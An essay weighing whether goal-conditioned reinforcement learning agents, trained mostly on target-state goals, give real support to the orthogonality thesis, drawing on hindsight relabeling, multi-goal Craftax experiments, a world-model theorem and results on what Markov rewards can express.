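# Whether State-Reaching Goals Are Rich Enough to Support the Orthogonality Thesis

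## The orthogonality thesis and agents that take a goal as input

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go together with more or less any final goal. The standard statement comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. On this view, a very capable machine could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on one island, computing digits of pi forever, or making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis matters mostly because it rules out the comforting idea that a smart enough machine will work out what is good and then do it.

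Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers in this field have built agents that seem to demonstrate the orthogonality thesis. These goal-conditioned agents are single trained systems that take a goal as one of their inputs. For example, the same network can push a box to the left or right side of a table, depending on the goal it is given. But these goals are usually target states, meaning ways the environment could be at one moment, such as the box sitting at a certain spot. Few authors have argued directly about how much we can learn from such agents about sand-counters and paperclip maximizers, though many have worked on parts of the question.

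### The thesis and its qualifications

The words "more or less" allow for three exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent may count as having a goal only if the goal affects its decisions, which requires processing power. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. Bostrom regards these as weak constraints. A footnote adds a more important limit. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, and giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal could still be very hard in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

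The orthogonality thesis is a fairly weak claim, as Richard Ngo notes in *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, because it covers the minds that could exist, not just the ones people are likely to build. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) nevertheless rejects any absolute separation of intelligence from values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved in organisms that had to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. Taken alone, this argument explains where existing minds came from but leaves open what someone could build on purpose.

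Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page of the Alignment Forum's wiki, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. According to the weak form, for every tractable goal there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that pursuing the goal brings no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Yudkowsky tests the strong form by imagining aliens who offer a person a fortune for every paperclip. The person would have no special trouble figuring out how to make a lot of paperclips. If the strong form is true, an agent that makes paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at it as the person working for pay. The strong form would be false if, for instance, such an agent had to be unable to notice how pointless paperclips are, and this inability made it worse at thinking in general.

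Neither form covers goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Yudkowsky also excludes goals that dictate the agent's reasons as well as its results, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. Both forms are claims about the whole space of designs, so they are compatible with a particular design being unable to hold some goals. For example, the theoretical agent AIXI-tl can only have goals that are direct functions of its own sensory data.

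### One agent per goal, or one agent for many goals

A goal-conditioned agent bears on a slightly different claim from Bostrom's. The blogger beren distinguishes orthogonality in design, where engineers could build an agent for any goal, from orthogonality at run time, where one agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post that summarizes beren's essay, points out that the difference lies in the order of the quantifiers:

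- **Design:** for every goal there is some possible agent that pursues it.
- **Run time:** there is some agent that can pursue every goal in a given set.

The agents in the design version need not have anything in common. A paperclip maximizer and a sand-counter could run on entirely different principles.

For the goals it covers, the run-time version is the stronger of the two, because fixing a switching agent's goal input at any one value gives an agent for that goal. The reverse does not follow, since someone could have a thousand specialist machines without knowing how to build one machine that does all their jobs.

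Beren argues that switching goals at run time is difficult for many agents. It is easy when a system has separate parts for predicting the world, searching for plans and scoring outcomes, because a designer can replace the scoring and keep the rest. Ngo gives the example of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible moves and scores where they lead. If the sign of every score is flipped, the program becomes very good at losing. Many trained agents don't have these separate parts. They learn which actions to take directly from one reward, and what they learn may be useless under another. An agent that must be ready for any goal also has to keep information that its current goal never needs. This gives me no reason to doubt Bostrom's thesis, since a specialist could exist for each goal even if a single agent that can pursue them all is hard to build. But it suggests why researchers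 who train goal-conditioned agents choose a limited family of goals.

### How a goal-conditioned policy works

At each step an agent is in some state s, which is the full situation of its environment. It picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward on average, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. This setup is called a Markov decision process, and *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, describes it as the most commonly accepted formalism in reinforcement learning.

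An ordinary agent of this kind has one reward and so, in effect, one goal. A goal-conditioned policy takes two inputs, the state s and a goal g, and the reward depends on g. The goal space, G, is the set of goals that the policy can accept. (Some versions use the whole history in place of the current state, as the agents in *General agents contain world models* (2025) do.)

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, worked out how to learn such a thing for many goals at once. A value function V(s) estimates how much discounted reward the agent will collect from state s onward. They replaced it with V(s, g; θ), usually shortened to V(s, g), where θ stands for the adjustable weights of a neural network. In their basic experiments the reward for entering a state s is:

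- 1 when s = g
- 0 otherwise

The attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal. In a deterministic environment, a goal one step away has value 1, and a goal three steps away has value V(s, g) = γ², or 0.81 when γ is 0.9. The value function therefore measures how near the goal is, and the agent pursues its goal by moving to wherever the value is highest.

One network can cover many goals because the goals resemble each other. In a table of values with a row for every state and a column for every goal, neighboring goals have similar columns, so the network can estimate columns it never saw. How well this works depends on which columns are missing. When Schaul and colleagues trained a network on a random half of the goals in a small grid, it reached a useful level of quality on the other half. When they trained only on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested on goals in the fourth,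 the network scored about 24 percent, on a scale where random behavior gets 0 and optimal behavior gets 100.

The early papers allowed goals other than single states. Schaul and colleagues listed sets of states, continuous regions and even arbitrary reward functions, encoded as vectors, as possible members of G. They used states in most of their experiments for simplicity, and put aside what they called the "thorny issue" of where goals come from. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) defined a goal as any yes-or-no test on a state, such as "the state is exactly g" or "the x coordinate equals 3". In their robot experiments, a goal specified the position of a box or puck, within some tolerance, but not where the robot's arm should end up. Target states nevertheless became the usual choice, and Klissarov and colleagues note that many works use the set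 of states as the set of goals, although the framework allows more.

### Learning from a failed attempt

Target states are probably appealing partly because they suit a very effective training method. When the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, an untrained agent almost never receives a 1, so it has little to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues addressed this with hindsight relabeling, which treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal.

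Take an invented example on a grid, with squares numbered by column and row. The agent starts at (1,1) and its goal is (4,1), three squares to the right. Knowing nothing, it goes up, up and right, passes through (1,2) and (1,3), and runs out of time at (2,3). The rewards are 0, 0 and 0. Now replay the same three moves with (2,3) written in as the goal. The rewards become 0, 0 and 1, and with γ at 0.9 the learning algorithm can work backward:

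| Move | Value if the goal is (4,1) | Value if the goal is (2,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Right from (1,3) | nothing learned | 1 |
| Up from (1,2) | nothing learned | 0.9 |
| Up from (1,1) | nothing learned | 0.81 |

The agent still doesn't know how to get to (4,1). But because the goal is an input to the network, learning about (2,3) also changes its estimates for nearby squares, and over many attempts the agent learns how to get around the whole grid. *GCHR* (2025), which describes a later method based on the same trick, explains that any state that comes later in the attempt can serve as the substitute goal, not just the last one, so (1,3) would also work.

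The gain from relabeling can be large. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a standard algorithm on a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit per step to match a target string. The algorithm could solve the puzzle for strings of up to 13 bits without relabeling and 50 bits with it. A 50-bit string has more than a quadrillion possible states.

The trick requires a learning algorithm that can learn from actions the agent chose for another purpose. Changing the goal must not change how the environment responds to an action. And for each state the agent reaches, it must be easy to find a goal that the state satisfies. This last condition is met automatically when goals are target states, because each state can serve as its own goal. When goals are other yes-or-no tests, the designer has to supply a rule for finding one that the state passes, though Andrychowicz and colleagues thought this was usually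 easy.

### Arriving and staying

"Reaching" a goal can mean arriving once or arriving and staying there, and the reward formula alone does not settle which. If the attempt ends on arrival, as in the experiments of Schaul and colleagues, the agent receives a reward of 1 once and gains nothing from being able to stop at the goal. If the attempt continues, it receives another 1 for every step it spends there, so with γ at 0.9, staying forever is worth 10 on arrival instead of 1. *A tale of two goals* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2025) makes the choice depend on the task. A maze ends when the agent gets to the right spot, while a balancing pole has to stay upright until time runs out. The objective in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) amounts to going to the goal and staying there.

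*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) measures both how often an agent reaches its goal at least once and how many steps it spends there. An agent that crosses the target for a single step out of 1,000 gets a perfect score on the first measure and almost zero on the second. When training rewarded only fast arrival, a simulated humanoid lunged at the target and fell over. To address this, the researchers counted the goal as reached only after the agent had matched it for several steps in a row. Even the simplest goal in this literature can therefore mean either reaching a state once or staying in it, and the second meaning already concerns more than one moment.

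### The inference in dispute

The argument from these agents to the orthogonality thesis combines Bostrom's thesis with what the goal-conditioned papers report. No single author lays it out in this form, but it goes roughly as follows.

1. One goal-conditioned policy pursues many different goals.
2. Its competence does not depend on which of those goals it gets.
3. So competence and goals are separable in that agent.
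4. **So the same holds for any goal (the step in dispute).**

The first step is a fact about existing systems. The second is only approximately true, because some targets are farther away or harder to maintain than others, and because competence in the four-room maze fell sharply for unfamiliar goals. A defender can reply that the strong form of the thesis permits an agent to do worse at goals that are harder in themselves. That reply explains the difficulty with distant targets but not the failure in the fourth room, where the goals were no harder and the agent just lacked training on them. More training would presumably close that gap.

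The third step also assumes that a goal supplied from outside can count as a final goal. Bostrom requires a final goal to play a working part in the agent's decisions, and the input to a goal-conditioned policy does this. Someone who requires more of a final goal, for example that the agent would resist having it changed, will reject the assumption.

The first three steps concern only the goals in G, which in most experiments are target states. The fourth extends the conclusion to goals outside G, such as computing digits of pi forever, which has no final state, or maximizing paperclips, which has no fixed target quantity. This requires a reason to think that what holds for target states also holds for these goals. The argument might rely on general reward functions, which have their own limits, or on something else. If this step fails, the demonstration covers much less than it appears to.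 That would not refute Bostrom's thesis, which only requires that some agent exist for each goal, and that agent might be nothing like a goal-conditioned policy.

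## The case that goal-conditioned agents support the thesis

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what can exist, so the natural way to support it is with examples. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends a restricted version: a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, provided the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong can ignore low levels of intelligence because anyone who can build a capable agent can also make it less capable.

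Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to hold that there is some reasonably simple goal that no capable agent could pursue. A capable agent that pursues a given goal rules that goal out as a counterexample. A goal-conditioned policy does this for every goal it can pursue competently, rather than for just one, as a specialist machine would. It also allows a cleaner comparison between goals, because its weights stay the same and only the goal input changes. With two specialists, the skill might come from different designs or training, and a skeptic could suspect that something about each goal helped.

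Examples can't show how often intelligence and particular goals go together. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many people read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated", which is a much stronger claim. Because researchers chose the goals in these experiments, the results don't show which goals would arise if nobody chose them. The agents are also far from the general intelligence that Bostrom has in mind, so applying the results to superintelligence requires extrapolation.

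### Useful and pointless targets

Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a single network on a bit-flipping puzzle, with a new random starting string and target for every attempt. A string of n bits has 2ⁿ possible targets, or about 1.1 quadrillion at n = 50, so the agent must have handled nearly all of its targets without having practiced them.

None of these targets is valuable, and the training doesn't rank any string above another, even one that happens to encode a word above one that is noise. Relabeling reinforces this, because any string the agent happens to reach can serve as the goal in later training.

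But 1.1 quadrillion overstates the variety. Only the positions where the current string differs from the target matter, so going from 000 to 101 and going from 110 to 011 both require flipping the first and third bits. One short rule, "flip any bit that doesn't match", covers every target. The network learned a rule that takes the goal as an input, which really does separate skill from goal, but it learned only one skill. Researchers still use the puzzle as a test. In *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, Vazaios and colleagues (2025) ran the 50-bit version with relabeling added to AlphaZero, a learning algorithm that searches ahead through possible moves.

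Other experiments use environments that come with an official task and reward. In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) hid the reward in three small test environments and had the agent practice reaching targets it chose itself. They then tested it on the official task and compared it with an agent trained on the official reward from the start.

On a grid with a cliff, the agent without the reward learned the best route slightly sooner than the agent with the reward. It also learned to reach all 38 reachable squares out of 48, and it learned them at nearly the same time. On a frozen lake, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time, it took two to three times as long as the agent with the reward to reach a similar level. In the third environment, a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley, and neither agent consistently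 reached the harder of the two hilltops. So the agent without the reward treated the official task like any other goal, and on the two grids this slowed its learning at most.

Average success rose and became steadier over training on the lake and in the valley, but success on individual goals swung up and down. Chance could explain the swings on the slippery lake but not in the valley, where nothing is random, and Åström and colleagues suspect that the agent was forgetting. They attribute the instability to the agent valuing no goal above the others. Training that treats all goals alike can therefore still leave the agent better at some goals than at others at any given point in training.

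### Learning 512 goals at once

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson et al., 2026) uses a much richer environment called Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and fighting in a world generated anew for each attempt. The agent never sees the same observation twice, so target states would be useless as goals. The researchers instead wrote 512 conditions that a program can check from the agent's observations, such as holding exactly four pieces of wood, having a cow directly to the left, or reaching a certain level of the dungeon. These goals are broader than target states because many different situations satisfy each one.

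In principle every step of play teaches the agent something about all 512 goals. But relabeling each step with every goal multiplies the work by 512, which is why most methods relabel with only a few. Matthews and colleagues changed the shape of the network instead. An ordinary goal-conditioned network takes a state and a goal and gives a value for each action. Theirs takes only the state and gives a whole table of values, with a row for each goal and a column for each action. After each step, training moves every row g toward

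R(s′, g) + γ · (the highest value in row g at s′)

where s′ is the new state and R(s′, g) is the reward that goal g assigns to it. To pursue a goal, the agent looks up that goal's row and takes the action with the highest value. This ran only 34 percent slower than learning about one goal at a time, and 264 times faster than relabeling with every goal.

That update doesn't use the goal the agent was pursuing, so the agent learns as much about pickaxes when its goal is to reach the lava as when its goal is to get a pickaxe, provided it sees the same things on the way. This separates learning about a world from wanting something in it about as completely as any system built so far.

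The separation has a price, since the network must work out values for every goal at each step and then throw away all but one row. It did worse than ordinary networks on some easy goals. The researchers got better results by training an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside it and mixing the two sets of values. Here are some success rates for the mixed version after a billion steps, in a simpler edition of the game with 136 goals:

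| Goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hold one piece of wood | 1.00 |
| Hold exactly nine saplings | 0.98 |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0.91 |
| Stand next to lava | 0.85 |
| Stand next to a diamond | about 0.35 |
| Hold one piece of iron | 0.00 |

The agent stands next to lava, which is pointless and dangerous in this game, nearly as reliably as it gets a stone pickaxe, which is useful. It succeeds at least nine times in ten on 93 of the 136 goals, and never or almost never on 28. Its success seems to depend a great deal on how hard a goal is, and not at all on whether the goal is worth achieving.

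In the 512-goal game, for example, the agent manages to hold exactly two arrows 81 percent of the time and exactly four 69 percent, but exactly one or exactly three only 1 percent, presumably because arrows come in pairs. A defender of the strong form of the thesis can accept such gaps in success rates, because the difficulty lies in the goal itself.

The results for iron are harder for the defender to explain. In the simpler game, the agent gets next to iron 95 percent of the time and makes a stone pickaxe 91 percent of the time. Mining iron requires both, yet the agent almost never collects any. Evidently, an agent that can do two things on command can't necessarily combine them. In the full game, the agent never reaches many of the goals, including every dungeon level below the first.

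### What competence at many goals requires

These experiments cover only the goals that the researchers tried. To extend the argument to other goals, a defender needs a reason to think that what such agents learn would serve those goals too. The best candidate is a theorem from *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues. It implies that any agent good enough at a wide enough set of goals must encode an accurate model of how its environment works, whatever its training or design.

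In the theorem, the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate δ, which means its chance of achieving a goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's chance. A world model is a set of estimates of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

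The proof works by offering the agent a kind of bet. Here is an invented version. Pulling a lever opens a hatch with some unknown probability P, and the agent gets a goal with two alternatives:

- press button A, then pull the lever 100 times and have the hatch open at most k times
- press button B, then pull the lever 100 times and have the hatch open more than k times

The first button the agent presses shows which outcome it is betting on. If P is not close to 0 or 1, a competent agent presses B when k is 0 and A when k is 100. It switches at some k in between, close to the typical number of openings, so k/100 at the switch is an estimate of P. Anyone can therefore estimate P from the agent's choices without looking inside it.

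Each pull takes two sub-goals and the button takes one, so 100 pulls make a goal of depth 201. In general, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Take P = 0.5, n = 201 and δ = 0. The top of the fraction is 0.5 and the bottom is 200, so the error is at most √0.0025, or 0.05. If δ is 0.5, the agent may succeed only half as often as the best possible agent. The bottom of the fraction drops to 100 and the bound rises to about 0.07. So even a fairly poor agent gives away a good estimate, if it is that good at goals this long. (In the lever example the true error is smaller still. The binomial probabilities for 100 pulls force an agent with δ = 0.5 to switch somewhere between 48 and 52, which puts the estimate within 0.02.)

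The bound becomes informative only as the goals get longer. At n = 1 the denominator is zero and the bound is infinite. At n = 2 it still isn't much use, because the bound for P = 0.5 is 0.71, and a blind guess of 0.5 could never be off by more than 0.5.

Richens and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that the empty bound reflects a real limit, not just a weak proof, for immediate goals, the short goals that an agent must achieve with its very next step. To be perfect at them, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Suppose every button in a room opens the hatch with the same probability. Then any button is a perfect choice, whether that probability is 1 percent or 99 percent, so no method could recover the probability from the agent's choices.

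Neither theorem covers ordinary target states. "Eventually reach state s" has a depth of 1, so the first theorem's bound is vacuous, and Theorem 2 doesn't apply because the state doesn't have to be reached at the next step. The paper assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so without a deadline even random wandering will eventually reach every target. An agent could therefore achieve every target-state goal while knowing almost nothing about its environment. Trained agents have more reason to learn because the discount factor rewards reaching the target quickly, but the first theorem doesn't account for speed.

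Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.17, for the least experienced agents and the shortest goals, to 0.03, for the most experienced agents and the longest goals. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, they had built these agents around an explicit world model. The test therefore confirms that outsiders can recover such a model from behavior, but it doesn't show that an agent designed without one will develop one.

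The theorem by Richens and colleagues helps the case for orthogonality, though their paper isn't about it. The probabilities in a world model describe the environment and contain no goal, so all the agent's goals can share one model. An accurate model is also enough, in principle, to find a good policy for any well-defined objective in that environment without further experience. The proof works even if the agent has mastered only a set of n suitable goals rather than every possible sequence.

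That suggests a way to build agents with goals outside the original goal space. One could extract the world model from an agent that is competent at enough sequences and give it to a planning program, along with a goal the agent was never trained on, such as visiting one particular room as often as possible. The result would be a new agent with a new goal, whose knowledge came entirely from an agent trained on the old goals. This is probably the best support for the disputed step from the goals in G to goals in general.

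One limitation is that the theorem proves only that the information is in the original agent's behavior, not that the agent can plan with it, so the agent might fail if someone gave it the new goal directly. This matters little here, since the thesis needs only some agent that can pursue the goal. A bigger limitation is that the new goal has to concern the states in the model, so a model whose states leave out paperclips would not help an agent maximize them.

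The error can also be large relative to the probability when an event is rare. For P = 0.01, n = 201 and δ = 0, it can be almost 0.01. A strange new goal might depend on such events, even though the old goals may never have required the agent to learn about them.

So the theorem supports the thesis only when the goal space is rich. Immediate goals give no evidence of a shared model, and target states without deadlines give very little.

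### Is a command a final goal?

A goal-conditioned agent gets its goal from outside, so one could object that its only final goal is to do as commanded, and that pushing the box left or right is a means to that. In that case, these experiments contain one final goal, however many targets the researchers used.

This reading is mathematically possible. If the designer includes the goal in the state, the separate rewards become a single reward for matching the command. Matthews and colleagues similarly point out that a goal-conditioned environment is indistinguishable from an ordinary one unless the training method uses the separation between goal and observation.

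The reply is to fix the input, which turns a goal-conditioned policy into an ordinary agent with one goal. An engineer can do this literally. The first layer of a typical network computes something like

W₁s + W₂g + b

where s is the state, g is the goal, and W₁, W₂ and b are learned numbers. If g never changes, W₂g is a constant, so the engineer can add it to b and delete the goal input. The new network behaves exactly as the old one did under that command, but it has no way to receive a command. It's hard to see in what sense it still has the goal of obeying.

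The case is even simpler for the network that learned 512 goals at once. Commands do not affect what it learns and only determine which row of the table the agent reads. Deleting 511 of the rows would leave an agent specialized in a single goal.

The altered network isn't obeying in the way that a soldier who only ever gets one order is, because the soldier would respond to a new order and the network can't. The reply does fail against a critic who requires an agent with a final goal to protect that goal from change. A program that pushes pucks around can't do this and probably doesn't represent the possibility that its goal could change. For that critic, these agents are not evidence for or against the thesis. Bostrom requires only that the goal play a working part in the agent's decisions, and a goal folded into the network's weights still does.

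### The cost of switching

Beren has doubts about switching goals at run time because of the computation it requires. Planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation, and a network that stores the results in advance avoids much of it, but only for the reward it was trained on. Beren connects this to the "no free lunch" theorems, which say roughly that no method beats the others on every problem. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that full generality takes a prohibitive amount of computation, and that full orthogonality is only one end of a trade-off.

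Matthews and colleagues found some evidence for this. They trained agents on random subsets of the 512 goals, using a standard algorithm that learns only about the goal the agent is pursuing. As the subsets grew, average success fell steadily. For the network that learns about every goal at once, success stopped falling beyond about 150 goals.

However, the same researchers also found that larger goal sets made the agents better at crafting a stone pickaxe, apparently because easier goals served as stepping stones. Andrychowicz and colleagues had already reported that training a robot on many goals can be easier than training it on one, even when only that one matters. The benefits of generality seem to outweigh its drawbacks in some cases, at least at this scale.

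Even where the ability to switch goals takes extra resources, an agent with that ability is still possible. The objection also doesn't apply to the strong form of the thesis, because an agent that specializes in one goal doesn't need to switch. Beren's argument would threaten the strong form only if specialists in pointless goals took more resources than specialists in useful ones, and nothing in these experiments suggests that they do. The extra resources do matter for predicting which agents people will choose to build.

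### Goals and beliefs that develop together

Some opponents doubt that knowledge and goals are independent. They point out that an agent can only represent a goal using concepts it has, so a bee can't want a promotion. Every agent is also smaller than the world it lives in, so even a very intelligent one has to simplify and may never be able to represent some goals.

They also argue that evolution and training select whole agents, so beliefs and goals develop together under the same pressure. Animals, for example, want food and mates rather than to spread their genes, and they have the senses and concepts those wants require. On similar grounds, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic". *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, concedes that reason alone can't compel a mind to adopt particular values. But it argues that selection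 among agents that compete and improve themselves favors goals that make use of intelligence and keep options open. If there is an end point, it would be the pursuit of intelligence itself rather than human morality or paperclips.

The point about concepts is correct, but the thesis already allows for it. Armstrong restricts the claim to goals of feasible complexity, and Bostrom makes an exception for minds too simple to hold a complicated goal.

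The point about selection is harder to dismiss. Goal-conditioned agents bear on it directly because they too are products of selection, in which training kept whatever helped them reach their goals. But the researchers rewarded success at any goal, and in the experiments of Åström and colleagues this produced an agent with no built-in favorite, which suggests that the result of selection depends on what is rewarded. The results don't refute the argument about competition, since these agents don't have to survive against rivals, but that argument concerns which minds will become common, not which are possible.

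Richens and colleagues' theorems show that these opponents are partly right. An agent needs no world model if it only has to achieve immediate goals, but it does need one to complete long sequences of them. So what an agent must know depends on the goals it has to be good at. But it can also use that knowledge for other goals, as when a model it learned by fetching wood and making pickaxes also contains the route to the lava.

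## The case that target states are too narrow a set of goals

Goals as varied as standing next to lava and making a stone pickaxe have the same form, since each is a condition that either holds or doesn't at a given moment. A critic can therefore accept everything goal-conditioned agents have achieved and still reject the last step of the argument, because success on a small and uniform class of goals doesn't justify a conclusion about nearly all goals. No single author has made this case in full, but simple counting and several theorems about which goals a reward can express support it.

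### Counting the goals in a small world

Take an invented world with just ten states, where any state can follow any other. The number of possible goals depends on what sort of thing a goal can be:

| Kind of goal | Example | How many |
|---|---|---|
| One target state | Be in state 4 | 10 |
| A non-empty set of acceptable states | Be in state 2, 4 or 7 | 1,023 |
| A strict ranking of all the states | 4 is best, then 9, then 1, and so on | 3,628,800 |
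| A set of acceptable three-step histories | Go 2, 7, 4 or go 9, 9, 1 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |

A three-step history is a sequence of three states, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 such histories. A goal of this kind either accepts or rejects each history, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible goals, a number with 302 digits.

A single target is a set with one member, so an agent that can reach all ten targets in a ten-state world covers about 1 percent of the possible sets of states. The share shrinks as the number of states grows. With twenty states, there are 20 targets, over a million sets and about 2.4 quintillion rankings.

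Pollsters can learn about a whole country from a tiny sample of a thousand people only because they pick the people more or less at random. Target states were not picked at random from the space of goals. They all have the same form, and in the bit-flipping puzzle one short rule covered all 1.1 quadrillion of them, so adding more targets tells us little about other kinds of goals. The 512 conditions in Craftax are more varied, but they are still yes-or-no tests.

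Counting goals also makes the critic's case look stronger than it is, because most of the goals in the bottom row are arbitrary lists that nobody would recognize as a purpose. In a larger world, most goals are too big to store. A typical set of 50-bit strings has no description shorter than a list with one bit for every possible string, which would fill about 140 terabytes. Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis excludes goals of infeasible complexity, which rules out nearly all of these. The critic therefore needs examples of goals that are easy to state but that target states cannot express.

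### What a single target leaves out

*Agent Design Space*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, contrasts goals with preferences that involve trade-offs. A doctor, for example, has to weigh suffering, life expectancy, quality of life and cost, which regularly conflict. A target state such as "the patient is perfectly healthy" doesn't help the doctor choose when no treatment can achieve it, because every option falls short and the target doesn't rank them.

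*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point with a small grid that has a goal square and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, walking straight into the fire and standing at the start forever count as equal failures. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, both earn 0. A perfect agent would never have to choose between them, but an agent that is still learning, or that can't get to the goal, would have no reason to stay out of the fire.

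A target state also leaves out how the agent gets there. Abel and colleagues ran an experiment on the same grid, with moves that slip sideways 35 percent of the time. They wanted the agent to follow either of two extremely cautious policies. Under these policies, an agent next to the fire makes a safe move at right angles to its route until a slip carries it forward. With the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent came close to this behavior but didn't quite match it. With a reward designed for the two policies, it quickly learned to follow one of them exactly.

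### Tasks that no reward can express

In that experiment, a better reward solved the problem. Rewards can be any numbers, so they can express degrees of failure and many trade-offs. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of some reward. If he is right, a simple way to address the critic's complaint about target states is to build agents that accept rewards as goals.

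Abel and colleagues tested this idea for Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest state, action and next state. In their setup, a designer has a task in mind and must write a reward that makes a learning agent carry it out. The designer can specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions. The rankings may be partial. A reward works for a set of acceptable policies if they all earn the same total from the start and every other policy earns less. Abel and colleagues proved that each type includes tasks for which no Markov reward works.

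Their clearest example has two states and two actions, and the agent has to use each action in exactly one of the states. They compare this to "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In an invented version, an agent walks back and forth between two rooms forever, and presses a red or a blue button each time it leaves a room. The designer wants it to press a different color in each room, but doesn't care which color goes with which room.

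Write L for a reward in the left room and R for one in the right room. If the agent starts on the left, a round trip is worth:

| Left room | Right room | Wanted? | Value of a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | L(red) + γR(blue) |
| Blue | Red | Yes | L(blue) + γR(red) |
| Red | Red | No | L(red) + γR(red) |
| Blue | Blue | No | L(blue) + γR(blue) |

The designer now has to choose the four rewards so that both wanted policies come out on top.

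1. The wanted policies have to be equally good, so call the value of each one M. Together they are worth 2M.
2. The unwanted policies contain the same four terms in a different arrangement, so together they are also worth 2M.
3. If neither unwanted policy is worth more than M, both must be worth exactly M.

So any reward that makes the wanted policies optimal also makes the unwanted ones optimal. (Repeating the round trip forever multiplies all four values by the same number, so it changes nothing.)

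Abel and colleagues also considered a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as they all beat the unacceptable ones. No reward can express the button task even under this standard, because the two acceptable policies have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both beat both of the others. The looser standard does help with some other tasks, such as ruling out only the policy of pressing blue in both rooms. A reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue puts that policy last, although no reward can make the other three policies equal to each other and still better than it.

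Another of their examples is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state consists of the agent's column and row. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. Suppose the agent might start on any square. All four moves must then be optimal on every square, since each begins an acceptable trip, so a zigzag is optimal too. The reward can't penalize a turn because the state contains no record of the last move.

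If the agent always starts on the same square and never slips, the task fails for a less interesting reason. A policy that goes right along the starting row and would go up anywhere else never leaves that row, so it behaves exactly like "always right", but it isn't one of the four acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues give a similar example in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. A critic of the orthogonality thesis shouldn't rely on these failures, because they depend only on what policies would do in states the agent never reaches.

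### How common the failures are

Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point, they generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies, in environments that usually had four states and three actions. For each set, an algorithm calculated how often the acceptable policies, and others that differ from them by one action, would visit each state. It then searched for a reward that ranks the acceptable policies above the others, and either found one or showed that none exists. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no such reward. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though the researchers warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

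The button example suggests why dissimilar policies are hard to express together. If every policy visits all the states, a reward that makes two policies optimal does the same for every policy that copies one or the other in each state. A pair of policies is therefore expressible under the strict standard only if they differ in exactly one state. With four states and three actions, just 10 percent of random pairs meet this condition.

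The result is much starker if we count every possible task, treating each non-empty set of policies as a task. Four states and three actions allow 3⁴ = 81 policies and about 2.4 × 10²⁴ such sets. A reward determines which policies are optimal only by determining which actions are best in each state. Each state has 7 non-empty sets of actions, so rewards can express 7⁴ = 2,401 of the sets of policies, or about one in 10²¹. This fraction exaggerates the limitation, as the count for the ten-state world did, because a typical set contains about 40 policies that have nothing in common. But it does show that replacing target states with Markov rewards doesn't come close to covering every possible task.

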